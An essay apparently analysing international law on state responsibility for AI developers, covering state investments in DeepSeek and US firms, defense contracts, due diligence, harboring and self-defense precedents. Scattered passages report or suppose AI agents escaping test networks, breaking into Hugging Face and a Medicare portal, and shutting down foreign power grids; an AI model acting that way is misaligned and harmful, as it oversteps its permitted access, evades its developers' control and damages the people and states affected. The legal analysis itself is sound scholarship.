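The United States, which was backing the contras against Nicaragua's government, accused Nicaragua of sending weapons to guerrillas in El Salvador. It had justified its own operations as help for El Salvador's self-defense, though it took no part in the hearings on the merits. The International Court of Justice therefore had to decide whether a state commits an armed attack by supplying guerrillas with weapons.

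In paragraph 195 of the 1986 judgment, the court accepted that a state can commit an armed attack without using its own army. Sending an armed band over the border counts if the operation's scale and effects would have made it an armed attack, rather than a frontier incident, had regular troops carried it out. Supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support may be an unlawful use of force or an unlawful intervention in another state's affairs, but it is not an armed attack and so does not give the victim a right of self-defense. On this view, Nicaragua had not committed an armed attack on El Salvador, even when the flow of weapons was at its peak and even if Nicaragua's government was behind it.

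The United States gave the contras tens of millions of dollars. Congress's 1983 budget legislation expressly funded intelligence agencies to support, "directly or indirectly", military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force against Nicaragua. But it held in paragraph 228 that the "mere supply of funds" did not, although it was undoubtedly intervention.

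The distinction between supplying weapons and supplying money can look artificial, because the recipient can buy weapons with the money. One possible defense is that a state chooses the means of violence when it supplies weapons but leaves that choice to the recipient when it supplies money. The word "mere" also leaves room for a different answer when the money comes with training, intelligence and advice.

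A state that is the victim of intervention can demand an end to the funding, claim reparation, and take countermeasures, but it cannot respond with force. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, that put pressure on a state to stop a wrong.

### The dispute over "substantial involvement"

The court took its description of an attack by armed bands from Article 3(g) of the Definition of Aggression, which the General Assembly adopted in 1974 to guide the Security Council. Article 3(g) covers the sending of armed bands, irregulars or mercenaries "by or on behalf of a State", if they carry out sufficiently grave acts of armed force against another state. It also covers the state's "substantial involvement therein".

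The scope of the phrase depends on what "therein" refers to. If it refers to the sending, the phrase covers a state that helps somebody else assemble and send a band. If it refers to the acts of force, the phrase also covers a state that trains, supplies and guides a band that set out on its own initiative. The drafting history does not settle which reading is correct. Six states, including the United States and Britain, had proposed to treat organizing, supporting or directing armed bands as aggression. Thirteen others had wanted to rule out self-defense against a state that organized or supported such bands. The final wording was a compromise that let each group claim some success.

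The court quoted the phrase and then excluded weapons and logistical support, without explaining what involvement would be enough. Two judges dissented on this point. Stephen Schwebel, an American, believed that Nicaragua had gone far beyond shipping weapons by training the Salvadoran guerrillas and letting their leaders command the war from its territory. He considered all this together to be substantial involvement, equivalent to an armed attack. He warned that the majority's rule would help predatory governments overthrow weaker ones while denying the victims what might be their only hope of survival.

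The British judge Sir Robert Jennings agreed that supplying weapons could not be an armed attack by itself. But he thought the majority went much too far in also excluding weapons combined with logistical and other support, because an army depends on its logistics. He added that the UN had never acquired the forces its founders planned, and that a narrow right of self-defense was dangerous while victims could not count on the UN to protect them.

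Jennings was more persuasive about logistics, since it is hard to see why a state that provides, moves and directs an army's supplies should be treated like one that sells it a few rifles. But the majority's rule has lasted. When Uganda claimed self-defense against rebels based in Congo, the court asked in 2005 whether Congo, or someone acting on its behalf, had sent them. Again it did not explain what substantial involvement might add.

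The most useful reading for a state worried about a foreign developer would treat the home state's own involvement as the armed attack. The worried state would then not have to prove effective control, because its complaint would be about what officials did, not what the company did. The text gives this reading some support, since Article 3 lists things that states do. If the phrase is instead a rule for attributing the band's attack to the home state, it competes with the stricter tests in the Articles on State Responsibility.

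Neither reading reaches a training run, because Article 3(g) requires a band that carries out grave acts of armed force.

### The Chinese state's holdings in DeepSeek

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is China's best-known AI developer. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of a hedge fund's AI research unit, and it took no outside money until June 2026. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that the company then raised about 50 billion yuan, which valued it at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Liang led the round himself with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, although there had been speculation that a state semiconductor fund would lead it.

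According to the news site stol.it, DeepSeek's commercial investors, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, invested through a partnership that Liang manages and accepted a five-year ban on selling and no votes. The exception was a state fund for the AI industry, which invested directly, with votes and no ban on selling. Stol.it noted that Reuters had not been able to verify this account. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, later described the same difference in voting rights and put the state fund's contribution at about 980 million yuan, less than 2% of the round. That money bought about 0.28% of the company, according to a registry entry in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

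*DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, from the business newsletter ciw.news, argues that the fund's position gives the state direct governance over DeepSeek's model plans, licensing and foreign deals, and refers to a "seat" for Beijing. But its evidence is only of voting rights, and a shareholder with 0.28% of the votes cannot decide any of those matters against a founder who, by the newsletter's own figure, controls about 84% of the company. A shareholders' agreement could give the fund a veto over particular decisions. Such an agreement would matter much more than the size of the holding, and a foreign government that wanted to rely on the fund's vote would need to find evidence of one.

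State investors put more money into DeepSeek in the round that the press reported in October. 郑 cites reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts, but by November the company registry listed a new investors' partnership as the owner of 17.265% of DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨 2026), China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and the state-backed broker CITIC Securities each own 7.65% of the partnership, and China Telecom owns 2.87%. State capital made up 27% of the round, according to press reports cited in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘 2026). If these figures are right, China Mobile indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek, and the round's state capital bought less than 5% of the company.

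None of the October investors has a vote. A company 99% owned by Liang manages both partnerships, so he controls their shares as well as his own. His stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The negotiations are also evidence against state control, because a government that controlled the company could presumably have had the terms it wanted. 杨 reports that DeepSeek screened would-be investors, showed them little information and left them almost no room to negotiate terms. Some managers of state money stayed out because they would not invest through a partnership of this kind.

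Chinese officials can put pressure on a developer's founder through regulators, prosecutors and the Communist Party, whether or not the state has invested in the company. Chinese law also obliges companies to assist with intelligence work. Share registers therefore show little about power in China, which makes the state's shares less important to a rival's case. The rival would still need evidence that officials had used their power to direct a particular piece of work.

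### American stakes in chips, steel and perhaps AI

The Trump administration has acquired or announced stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. When Cato described their status, 15 of the deals had closed, four had closed in part, and 22 had only been announced, so the headline overstates what the government owned. Even a closed deal may give the government only a warrant, a right to buy shares later. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, including warrants, worth about $30 billion.

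The largest holding is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired 433 million shares for $8.9 billion, much of it grant money already owed to Intel under Congress's program for the chip industry. Klaassen (2026) explains in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the 9.9% stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder, and calls the administration's stakes "bids for control". That description fits Intel poorly, because the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. U.S. Steel is a better example, because the "golden share" the government received there in 2025 lets it veto certain corporate decisions.

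Talk of the US government taking stakes in AI developers began in the summer of 2026. On June 5, Trump told reporters that the public might become partners in the AI revolution. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this idea with Senator Bernie Sanders's support for public ownership. By July 2, the press was reporting that OpenAI could give the government a 5% stake (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the idea as part of a plan to let Americans share in the profits of AI, and cites a source who told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

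When *TIME* magazine asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, October 1, 2026). In the same interview he ruled out nationalizing the leading AI laboratories, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. In late November he told the New York Post that he had thought about a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, but had not brought it up, according to TASS's *Trump says US could acquire stake in Nvidia*. He also told CNBC that he worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. These accounts describe remarks and discussions, not a completed purchase of shares in any of the three companies.

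### Defense contracts

Contracts are an older tie. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI prototypes for national security, but it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use shows that a supplier can refuse what a ministry wants and stay in business.

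DeepSeek's relations with the Chinese military are harder to establish. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that the procurement records of the armed forces and their suppliers mentioned it more than 150 times. This is an accusation by a rival government. DeepSeek also publishes its main models for anyone to download, so a military unit could use them without an agreement with the company. A record that an army bought servers to run a DeepSeek model therefore does not show that DeepSeek was working for the army.

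### What a rival could prove from each tie

A subsidy shows that a government wants a kind of work to continue, but not who decides how the company does it. The conditions attached to a grant may be more informative. If a ministry pays for a training run on condition that the model learns to break into a named country's networks, that condition is an instruction under Article 8 and makes the training attributable to the state. Without the condition, the ministry would only be subsidizing the company's own project.

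A minority shareholder can be outvoted on every decision. Even a company that a state wholly owns is legally separate from it in most cases, so Washington's 9.9% of Intel and the few percent of DeepSeek in state hands fall far short of what attribution requires. If investment were enough, China would be responsible for the conduct of a large part of its start-up industry. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in the country's private-equity market in 2025, according to Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. The United States would be responsible for the conduct of a chipmaker, several mining companies and several builders of quantum computers. Both governments invest so widely that they have little reason to accept such a rule.

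The state fund's vote in DeepSeek deserves more attention than its 0.28% stake would suggest, because Liang refused votes to investors who paid ten times as much. The fund may have wanted the vote for access to information. Shareholders can usually attend meetings and read minutes and accounts, so the vote may help to prove that Chinese officials knew what the company was planning. That knowledge would not establish state control, but it can matter when the complaint is that a state failed to prevent harm.

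A golden share can give a state a veto no matter how small its holding is. In 2021 a body owned by Chinese state institutions took a 1% stake in an important ByteDance subsidiary, which came with the right to name one of its three directors. According to press reports in September 2025, American officials invoked the government's golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from ending most work at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. A foreign state harmed by the plant's continued operation could fairly blame the United States for keeping it open, but not for how U.S. Steel runs its other mills.

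A veto over an AI developer's decisions would be most dangerous to the home state if it covered shutdowns. Suppose a company's agents accidentally break into a foreign power grid and its board votes to withdraw them. If the government uses a golden share to block the withdrawal, the agents stay in the grid because of a state decision. The victim would then have a strong argument that everything the agents did after the veto was attributable to the state, even though the government owned only one share and had no part in training the model.

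Contracts can be the best evidence, because they may set out in writing what the state asked for. Buying ordinary licenses shows only that the state is a customer. If officials closely specified the Pentagon's prototypes, a foreign government could try to attribute that work to the United States, but not the general-purpose models the prototypes were built on.

A developer might have a grant, a state shareholder and a military contract at once, and rivals are likely to add these ties together. Several ties can make it more plausible that officials were giving orders, but they are not a substitute for the orders. The contras had several such ties to the United States, and the court still found no effective control of their operations. A government's influence is also not always greatest where it owns shares. CBS News credits the White House with an instrumental role in the reinstatement of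 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, when the government was only considering a stake in the company. How that happened would be more useful evidence on the question of control than the list of 41 investments.

### Paying a business and paying an army

The contras existed to fight, and the text of the 1983 legislation makes clear that Congress funded them for military operations in Nicaragua. An investor in DeepSeek or OpenAI pays for chips, electricity and salaries at a company that earns its revenue from customers. To connect that money with an attack, a foreign government would have to show that somebody planned the attack and that the investor was paying for it.

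Paying the contras was unlawful intervention because it supported an armed campaign to coerce another state. A government that invests in a company at home does not coerce another state by doing so, so the investment normally breaches no rule. Since paying for a rebellion does not justify a forcible response, it would be strange if paying for lawful research did. Governments that distrust state-linked developers have chosen milder measures. In October 2026 the United States barred its agencies from using DeepSeek, according to headlines in The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*.

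Those who favor strikes can answer that frontier AI is no ordinary business. In their view, a developer close to superintelligence is building the most powerful weapon in history, and a government that buys chips for it is supplying ammunition. They would add that whether the business is lawful depends on the home state's own law, which that state can write as it likes.

That answer is strongest as a claim about danger, and it might justify new treaties or export controls, but it does not change the result under the present rules on armed attack. States pay private companies to build missiles, and their neighbors do not treat the payment as an armed attack, even when it alarms them. Even if a court accepted that chips were ammunition, the Nicaragua judgment holds that supplying weapons to people who are already fighting is not an armed attack. Supplying a developer that is not fighting anyone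 is even less likely to count as one.

The home state's position would get worse if it knowingly kept supporting the developer after the attacks began. A government might learn that a developer's executives are using their model to shut down power stations in a neighboring country, yet go on supplying cheap electricity, server time and money. Under the majority's rule in Nicaragua, this support could be an unlawful use of force but not an armed attack. Under Jennings's approach, the server time would resemble logistical support, and if the state also supplied intelligence about the neighbor's grid, he might have found an armed attack by the state. If the government cut off its support as soon as it learned of the attacks, neither approach would help the victim much, and the victim would have to base its complaint on the steps the government failed to take to stop them.

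## Harboring and failure to prevent

A government that has a duty to stop a private company from harming another country breaks international law if it fails to take reasonable steps to do so. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. The failure is the government's own conduct, so the victim does not have to show that the company worked for the state. A breach entitles the victim to reparation and to take certain measures of pressure, but it does not entitle it to use force.

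Harboring is the more serious accusation that a government knowingly let a violent group use its territory as a base for attacks. The United States made this accusation against the Taliban when it went to war in Afghanistan in 2001, and lawyers still disagree about whether that war changed the law of self-defense.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters off Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain suspected that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but could not prove it. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) did not identify the minelayers, and the case depended on what Albania had known.

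The court refused to presume that a state knows of every unlawful act on its territory. But it recognized that a foreign victim can rarely collect evidence there, so it let Britain rely on indirect evidence as long as that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and its lookouts could hardly have missed a minelaying operation so near the coast. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and should therefore have told shipping about it and warned the approaching warships. IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) reproduces the passage in which the court based this duty partly on a general rule that no state may "allow knowingly" its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

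Albania had to pay Britain about £844,000, although nobody had shown that it laid the mines. Three weeks after the explosions, Britain had also sent its navy back to sweep the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to collect the mines as evidence. Britain defended this as self-help, but the court held that it violated Albania's sovereignty and treated Albania's failures only as mitigation. A state that raided a foreign datacenter to secure evidence of a developer's break-ins would face the same objection.

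### Inaction in Zaire and Serbia

A state's failure to act against rebels on its territory is not always a breach. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) records that Congo sued Uganda in June 1999. Uganda counterclaimed, alleging among other things that Zaire, as Congo was called until 1997, had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels near the border. In paragraph 301 of the 2005 judgment, the court held that Zaire's inaction did not amount to tolerating the rebels or acquiescing in their activities. The area was mountainous and far from the capital, President Mobutu's government had almost no presence there, and rebels hostile to Zaire operated there too. Judge Pieter Kooijmans objected that Congo should have had to show what efforts it had made, since a state knows its own efforts best.

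Serbia had much more influence over the killers at Srebrenica. In the Bosnian case, the court did not attribute the massacres to Serbia, but it still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent them. Serbia must have been aware of a serious risk of genocide and did nothing to avert it. Bosnia could establish this breach without proving that Serbian pressure would have worked. It needed that proof to get compensation, and because it did not have it, it got only a declaration that Serbia had broken the law. The duty to prevent genocide comes from the Genocide Convention, and the court warned against reading its judgment as a general rule on prevention. But the judgment shows that a state can breach a duty to prevent an act even when the act is not attributed to it.

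### Failing to regulate private companies

An AI developer is more like a polluting factory than a rebel army, so environmental law may be a better guide to what the developer's home state owes other countries. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a private smelter in Canada damaged property in the United States. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, when the harm is serious and shown by clear and convincing evidence.

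In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this line of cases to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion, which is not binding but carries great weight. Some governments had argued that private companies' emissions are not attributable to states. The court answered that the relevant conduct is the state's own failure to regulate, so it did not need to attribute the companies' emissions to the state. The state's conduct may include granting fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licenses. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* adds that private actors' conduct helps determine both what a state must do and whether it has done enough. By analogy, a government that licenses a training run without asking about the dangers might be breaching a duty of its own.

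Under the opinion, diligence requires a state to have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make them work. The state must also seek scientific information, assess risks in advance, and notify and consult other states. The duty becomes stricter as the harm becomes more likely or more severe, and richer states with developed institutions must do more. A state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to disregard plausible signs of danger.

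All of this concerns environmental harm, and some governments do not accept even a narrower duty for computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts through information technology. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard due diligence online as a legal obligation, but Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that states' practice is enough to establish one. The Tallinn Manual accepts the obligation but interprets it as requiring a state to stop harmful operations it knows about, not to take general precautions against future ones. On that reading, a home state would have to act once it learned that a developer's agents were attacking a foreign network, but would not have to inspect the developer's tests beforehand.

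### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk. They combine the principle with the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from threats, including threats from private parties. They also see a practical advantage in using human rights law, because courts and monitoring bodies already exist to hear complaints.

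A strong version of the precautionary principle would make developers prove that a product is safe before they sell it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical, since developers have most of the information, but admit that it lacks enough international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to hold that precaution reverses the burden of proof. A weaker version, which Druzin and colleagues trace to the jurist James Crawford, treats the principle as a justification for regulating. A government could use it to defend restrictions on a technology with uncertain risks against a trade complaint, but would break no rule by leaving the technology unregulated.

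The legal scholar John McGinnis objects that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and the existential danger is speculative. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts that a large margin of safety makes sense when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can calculate its probability.

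The case for precaution has become stronger since Druzin and colleagues wrote, because the climate opinion treats precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires. The argument from the right to life is less useful to a foreign government, because states owe human rights duties mainly to people in their territory or under their control. The United States denies that its main human rights treaty protects anyone else, but the UN committee that monitors the treaty says it also protects people abroad whose deaths are a direct and foreseeable result of activities in a state's territory. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right on every point, a state that fails to regulate AI has broken a duty to regulate but has not attacked anyone.

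### Knowledge, capacity and reasonable steps

Suppose a developer reports to its regulator that its newest agents escaped from a closed test network in three trials out of a hundred, without reaching any foreign computer. The report may not be enough under the Corfu Channel rule, because Albania knew that mines were in the water and that ships were about to pass over them, while the regulator knows only that something might go wrong somewhere. Under the climate opinion's approach, however, the report is the kind of plausible warning that a state must not disregard.

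The difference matters most when a government prefers not to ask its developers for information. If a victim has to prove actual knowledge, a state that never demands test results faces little risk of being held responsible, while a state that inspects its developers creates evidence that could be used against it. A duty to look for information removes the advantage of not asking, which is a good reason to extend the environmental approach to AI. Washington would also find it hard to deny knowing about the general danger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

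The United States could not use Zaire's excuse that the government hardly reached the region, because a US directive led Anthropic to disable two models the same night. But a government that can stop sales of a model may still be unable to make it safe. The International Court of Justice expects states to use readily available technology, and no developer has a technique that guarantees an agent will stay within its limits. A state could still require developers to isolate their tests, keep and monitor logs, and have a way to shut agents down.

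When anyone can download a developer's models, as with DeepSeek's, the home state has to exercise diligence before release. Once thousands of people have copied a model, the state can order the developer to take the files down, but it cannot recall the copies. A government that ignored test results showing that a model had dangerous hacking abilities, and let the company publish it, could not excuse itself by saying it was powerless afterwards.

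After an incident, the most basic step is to warn the victim. OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the Medicare break-in to tell the Australian government. If American officials had known during those weeks and kept quiet, Australia's complaint against the United States would have resembled Britain's complaint against Albania. No treaty treats a company's knowledge as the state's, so a country that wants to be able to warn others needs a law requiring developers to report such incidents to the government.

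### Domestic rules as evidence of diligence

A court judging a home state's diligence would probably compare its rules with those of other states. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice counted international standards, including non-binding ones, as evidence of what diligence requires. Domestic statutes are not international standards, but a state will find it hard to argue that a safeguard is impractical if several other governments already impose it.

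In early 2025, Druzin and colleagues surveyed the field and complained that no law addressed the risk of extinction. California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic harms, and President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Several governments have acted since.

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. But the Act excludes systems that states use only for military or national security purposes. It also generally does not apply to research and testing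 before a model reaches the market, and the Medicare agent was running in an internal test.

In the United States, most of the binding rules on frontier safety come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The statute defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Under the law of state responsibility, California and New York are organs of the United States, so their laws count as American measures. By the same rule, a foreign government could complain if the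 federal government blocked these laws without replacing them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, in which the companies agreed to police themselves (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

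A victim would argue that a promise without enforcement falls short of the working national system that the climate opinion requires. Washington could answer that the duty of diligence lets it choose its means, that the accord supplements the state laws, and that its use of export controls in June shows it will compel a company when necessary. That answer is plausible for a first accident. It would be much weaker after a second accident caused by the same company's agents, if the auditor had warned of it and no official had the power to require a remedy.

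Domestic rules can also help the victim. If the home state's legislature has listed loss of control among the dangers of AI, the state will have difficulty arguing that an escape was unforeseeable. But the same law is evidence that the state was trying to prevent an escape, so a court should hesitate to penalize the state for describing the danger accurately.

### Two treaty models for private activity

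States have sometimes decided that ordinary due diligence is not enough for a dangerous private activity. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, they bear international responsibility for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. They must also authorize and continuously supervise what companies do there. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States had wanted to let companies in, so the drafters compromised by allowing companies and making states responsible for them. A later convention makes the launching state pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if it took every precaution.

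If a similar rule had applied to AI, Australia could have taken its complaint about the Medicare agent directly to the US government without establishing who ordered the test. Article VI does not cover AI as such, although it would cover a company that trained a model on a satellite, because the computers would be in space. The article also does not state that a private company's attack from space is an armed attack by the company's home state. Some lawyers would infer this from the word "responsibility". Others would limit the article to breaches of the treaty and claims for reparation, and no case has tested either view.

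Security Council Resolution 1540 bars states from supporting non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws against such efforts. States must also secure dangerous materials and control exports. The Council adopted the resolution in 2004, after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. A state that neglects these duties is responsible for its own failure, but the resolution does not turn a smuggler's conduct into the state's or authorize other states to use force.

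Resolution 1540 does not mention AI. Its duties might still matter if a developer's model helped a terrorist group make a biological weapon, because the resolution requires states to have laws against that kind of assistance. Even a broader version would not easily cover frontier developers, because the resolution defines a non-state actor as one that acts without a state's lawful authority, and a company that builds a model with its government's permission hardly fits that definition. The Security Council could write a new resolution for AI, but the United States and China, home to most leading developers, can each veto it.

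### Reparation and countermeasures

A victim that wants compensation for a home state's failure to regulate must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the failure and the damage. In the climate opinion, the court thought this standard flexible enough for difficult cases but refused to presume the link. If an escaped agent disables a hospital network, the victim would need evidence that proper supervision would have contained the agent or caught it in time. Its case would be easier if the regulator had ignored a report about the weakness the agent used.

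Countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty with the home state, do not depend on proof of damage in quite the same way. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, the injured state must first demand compliance. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The measures must end once the other state complies. Article 50 rules out the threat or use of force.

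A country whose hospitals had suffered could suspend an aviation or trade agreement until the home state ordered the developer to contain its agents. It might also break into the developer's servers and disable the agents, if it could do so without using force. The home state could normally object to that intrusion as a violation of its sovereignty, but its own breach would weaken the objection. Such countermeasures are perhaps the best legal basis for the milder kinds of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But they fit the plan poorly, because it calls for rivals to act before a dangerous system exists, and countermeasures must respond to a breach that has already happened. A state that acts on a mistaken belief that there was a breach commits a wrong of its own.

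It is unclear whether a home state can be in breach before anyone has been hurt. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. But the court said in the climate opinion that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not it causes harm. These statements can both be true if the duty to have a regulatory system is separate from the duty to prevent a particular disaster. A rival state that wanted to act before any harm occurred would have to rely on the duty to regulate, and would first have to persuade other governments that this duty covers AI.

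Other forms of pressure do not require a breach. A state may refuse to buy a developer's products or stop exporting chips to the developer's country, unless it has promised otherwise.

### The Taliban and al-Qaeda

The American war in Afghanistan is the strongest precedent for treating a state's failure to act as a reason for force. The UN Security Council had already deplored the safe haven the Taliban gave Osama bin Laden and his training camps, and in October 1999 it demanded that they hand him over. The Taliban had not complied when al-Qaeda attacked the United States on September 11, 2001.

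The bombing began on October 7. In *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001), the United States reported to the United Nations that it was acting in self-defense. It claimed to have "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaeda, with Taliban support, had played a central role in the attacks. It said the Taliban had made the attacks possible, and allowed the threat to continue, by deciding to let al-Qaeda use Afghanistan as a base and refusing to change that policy. It did not claim that the Taliban had ordered or controlled the attacks, or had known of them in advance. It named al-Qaeda's training camps and the Taliban's military installations as targets.

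Supporters of the war often cite two Security Council resolutions from the weeks before it. Resolution 1368, passed the day after the attacks, recognizes the right of self-defense in its preamble and states that those who aided or harbored the perpetrators "will be held accountable". Resolution 1373, of September 28, reaffirms the right and orders all states to deny safe haven to terrorists and stop financing them. Neither resolution names Afghanistan, the Taliban or al-Qaeda, calls the events an armed attack, or authorizes anyone to use force. Both call international terrorism a threat to peace, which is the condition for Council action, not for self-defense by a state. Holding a government accountable for harboring could equally mean imposing sanctions or requiring reparation instead of going to war.

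Other governments were unusually supportive. NATO invoked its mutual defense clause for the first time, British forces took part from the first day, and Russia and China accepted the operation. Iran and Iraq were among the few that condemned it. In November the Council condemned the Taliban for letting al-Qaeda use the country and backed Afghan efforts to replace them, but gave no opinion on the legal basis for the American campaign.

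### Three readings of the precedent

Some lawyers conclude that in 2001 states accepted a lower standard of attribution for self-defense, under which a government that knowingly harbors a group is responsible for the group's armed attacks. This would explain why the United States' bombing of the Taliban's forces drew so little protest. Other cases offer less support for this view. When Israel bombed the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunisia in 1985, it argued that Tunisia had knowingly harbored the group, but the Security Council condemned the raid as armed aggression. In 2005, the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim of self-defense without applying a harboring rule. In later campaigns, such as the one against Islamic State in Syria, most governments insisted that they were targeting the armed group, not the state it operated from.

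Others see Afghanistan as a single exception. Al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people and promised more attacks. The Taliban had defied the Council for two years, only three governments had ever recognized them, and the rival administration that held Afghanistan's UN seat was fighting them. These facts explain why few states wanted to defend the Taliban, and tolerance for one war is weak evidence of a new rule. But lawyers who take this view have to say which of the facts mattered, because if all of them did, the war is no precedent for other cases.

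Another possible reading does not rely on attribution. On this reading, al-Qaeda itself committed the armed attack, the United States was entitled to respond to al-Qaeda, and the Taliban's refusal to act matters only because it made force on Afghan territory necessary. This fits most of the later practice and explains the strikes on the training camps. It is much harder to reconcile with the strikes on Taliban installations and the overthrow of the government. Supporters can answer that Taliban troops stood in the way, but that would justify only the force needed to get past them. If they argue instead that the Taliban were substantially involved in the attacks, they are again treating the Taliban as an attacker.

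None of the three readings explains everything. The lower standard best explains why the United States listed the Taliban's forces as targets, but one war that nearly everyone supported is limited evidence for it, especially after the court's later judgments. A state that relied on the lower standard against another government would be asking for a change in the law.

### A home state that shelters a developer

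A state could not rely on the Afghan precedent merely because another government knows that a developer in its territory is training a dangerous model. Al-Qaeda had carried out an attack, had bombed two American embassies three years earlier, and was still training people for more attacks. A developer that is only training its next model has not attacked anyone, so its home state may be careless but is not harboring an attacker.

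Runaway agents are a harder case. Suppose agents escape from a test and shut down a foreign power grid, and the home government, which could order the developer to switch them off, does nothing for a week. Its inaction clearly breaches its duty of due diligence, and is more like Albania's than Zaire's. The victim state would have to establish that the accident was an armed attack before it could call the inaction harboring, and that is doubtful if nobody intended the accident. If the government keeps the agents running to extract concessions, it may have adopted the blackout as its own act.

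The precedent fits best when a company's executives have chosen to attack. For example, they might use their model to shut down hospitals in another country and announce that they will do it again. The victim state traces the operation to one datacenter and asks the home state to close it and arrest the executives. The government accepts the evidence but refuses because the company is valuable. If harboring is enough for attribution, the refusal makes the attack the home state's own, and the victim may strike its armed forces as well as the datacenter, within the limits of necessity and proportionality. If Afghanistan was an exception, the home state owes reparation and must expect countermeasures, but it has not attacked anyone. If self-defense does not require attribution, the victim may claim a right to use force against the company alone, on the ground that the home state is unwilling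 to stop it.

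## Using force against the developer without blaming the state

A state attacked by a company may argue that it can defend itself without blaming the company's home state. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" without specifying the attacker, so on one view a private group can commit an armed attack by itself. The victim may then strike the group wherever it operates, even on the territory of a state that had no part in the attack. The victim would not have to prove attribution, but it would have to explain why an innocent state must accept foreign strikes on its territory. The usual answer is that this state was "unwilling or unable" to stop the attackers.

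### The raid on the Caroline

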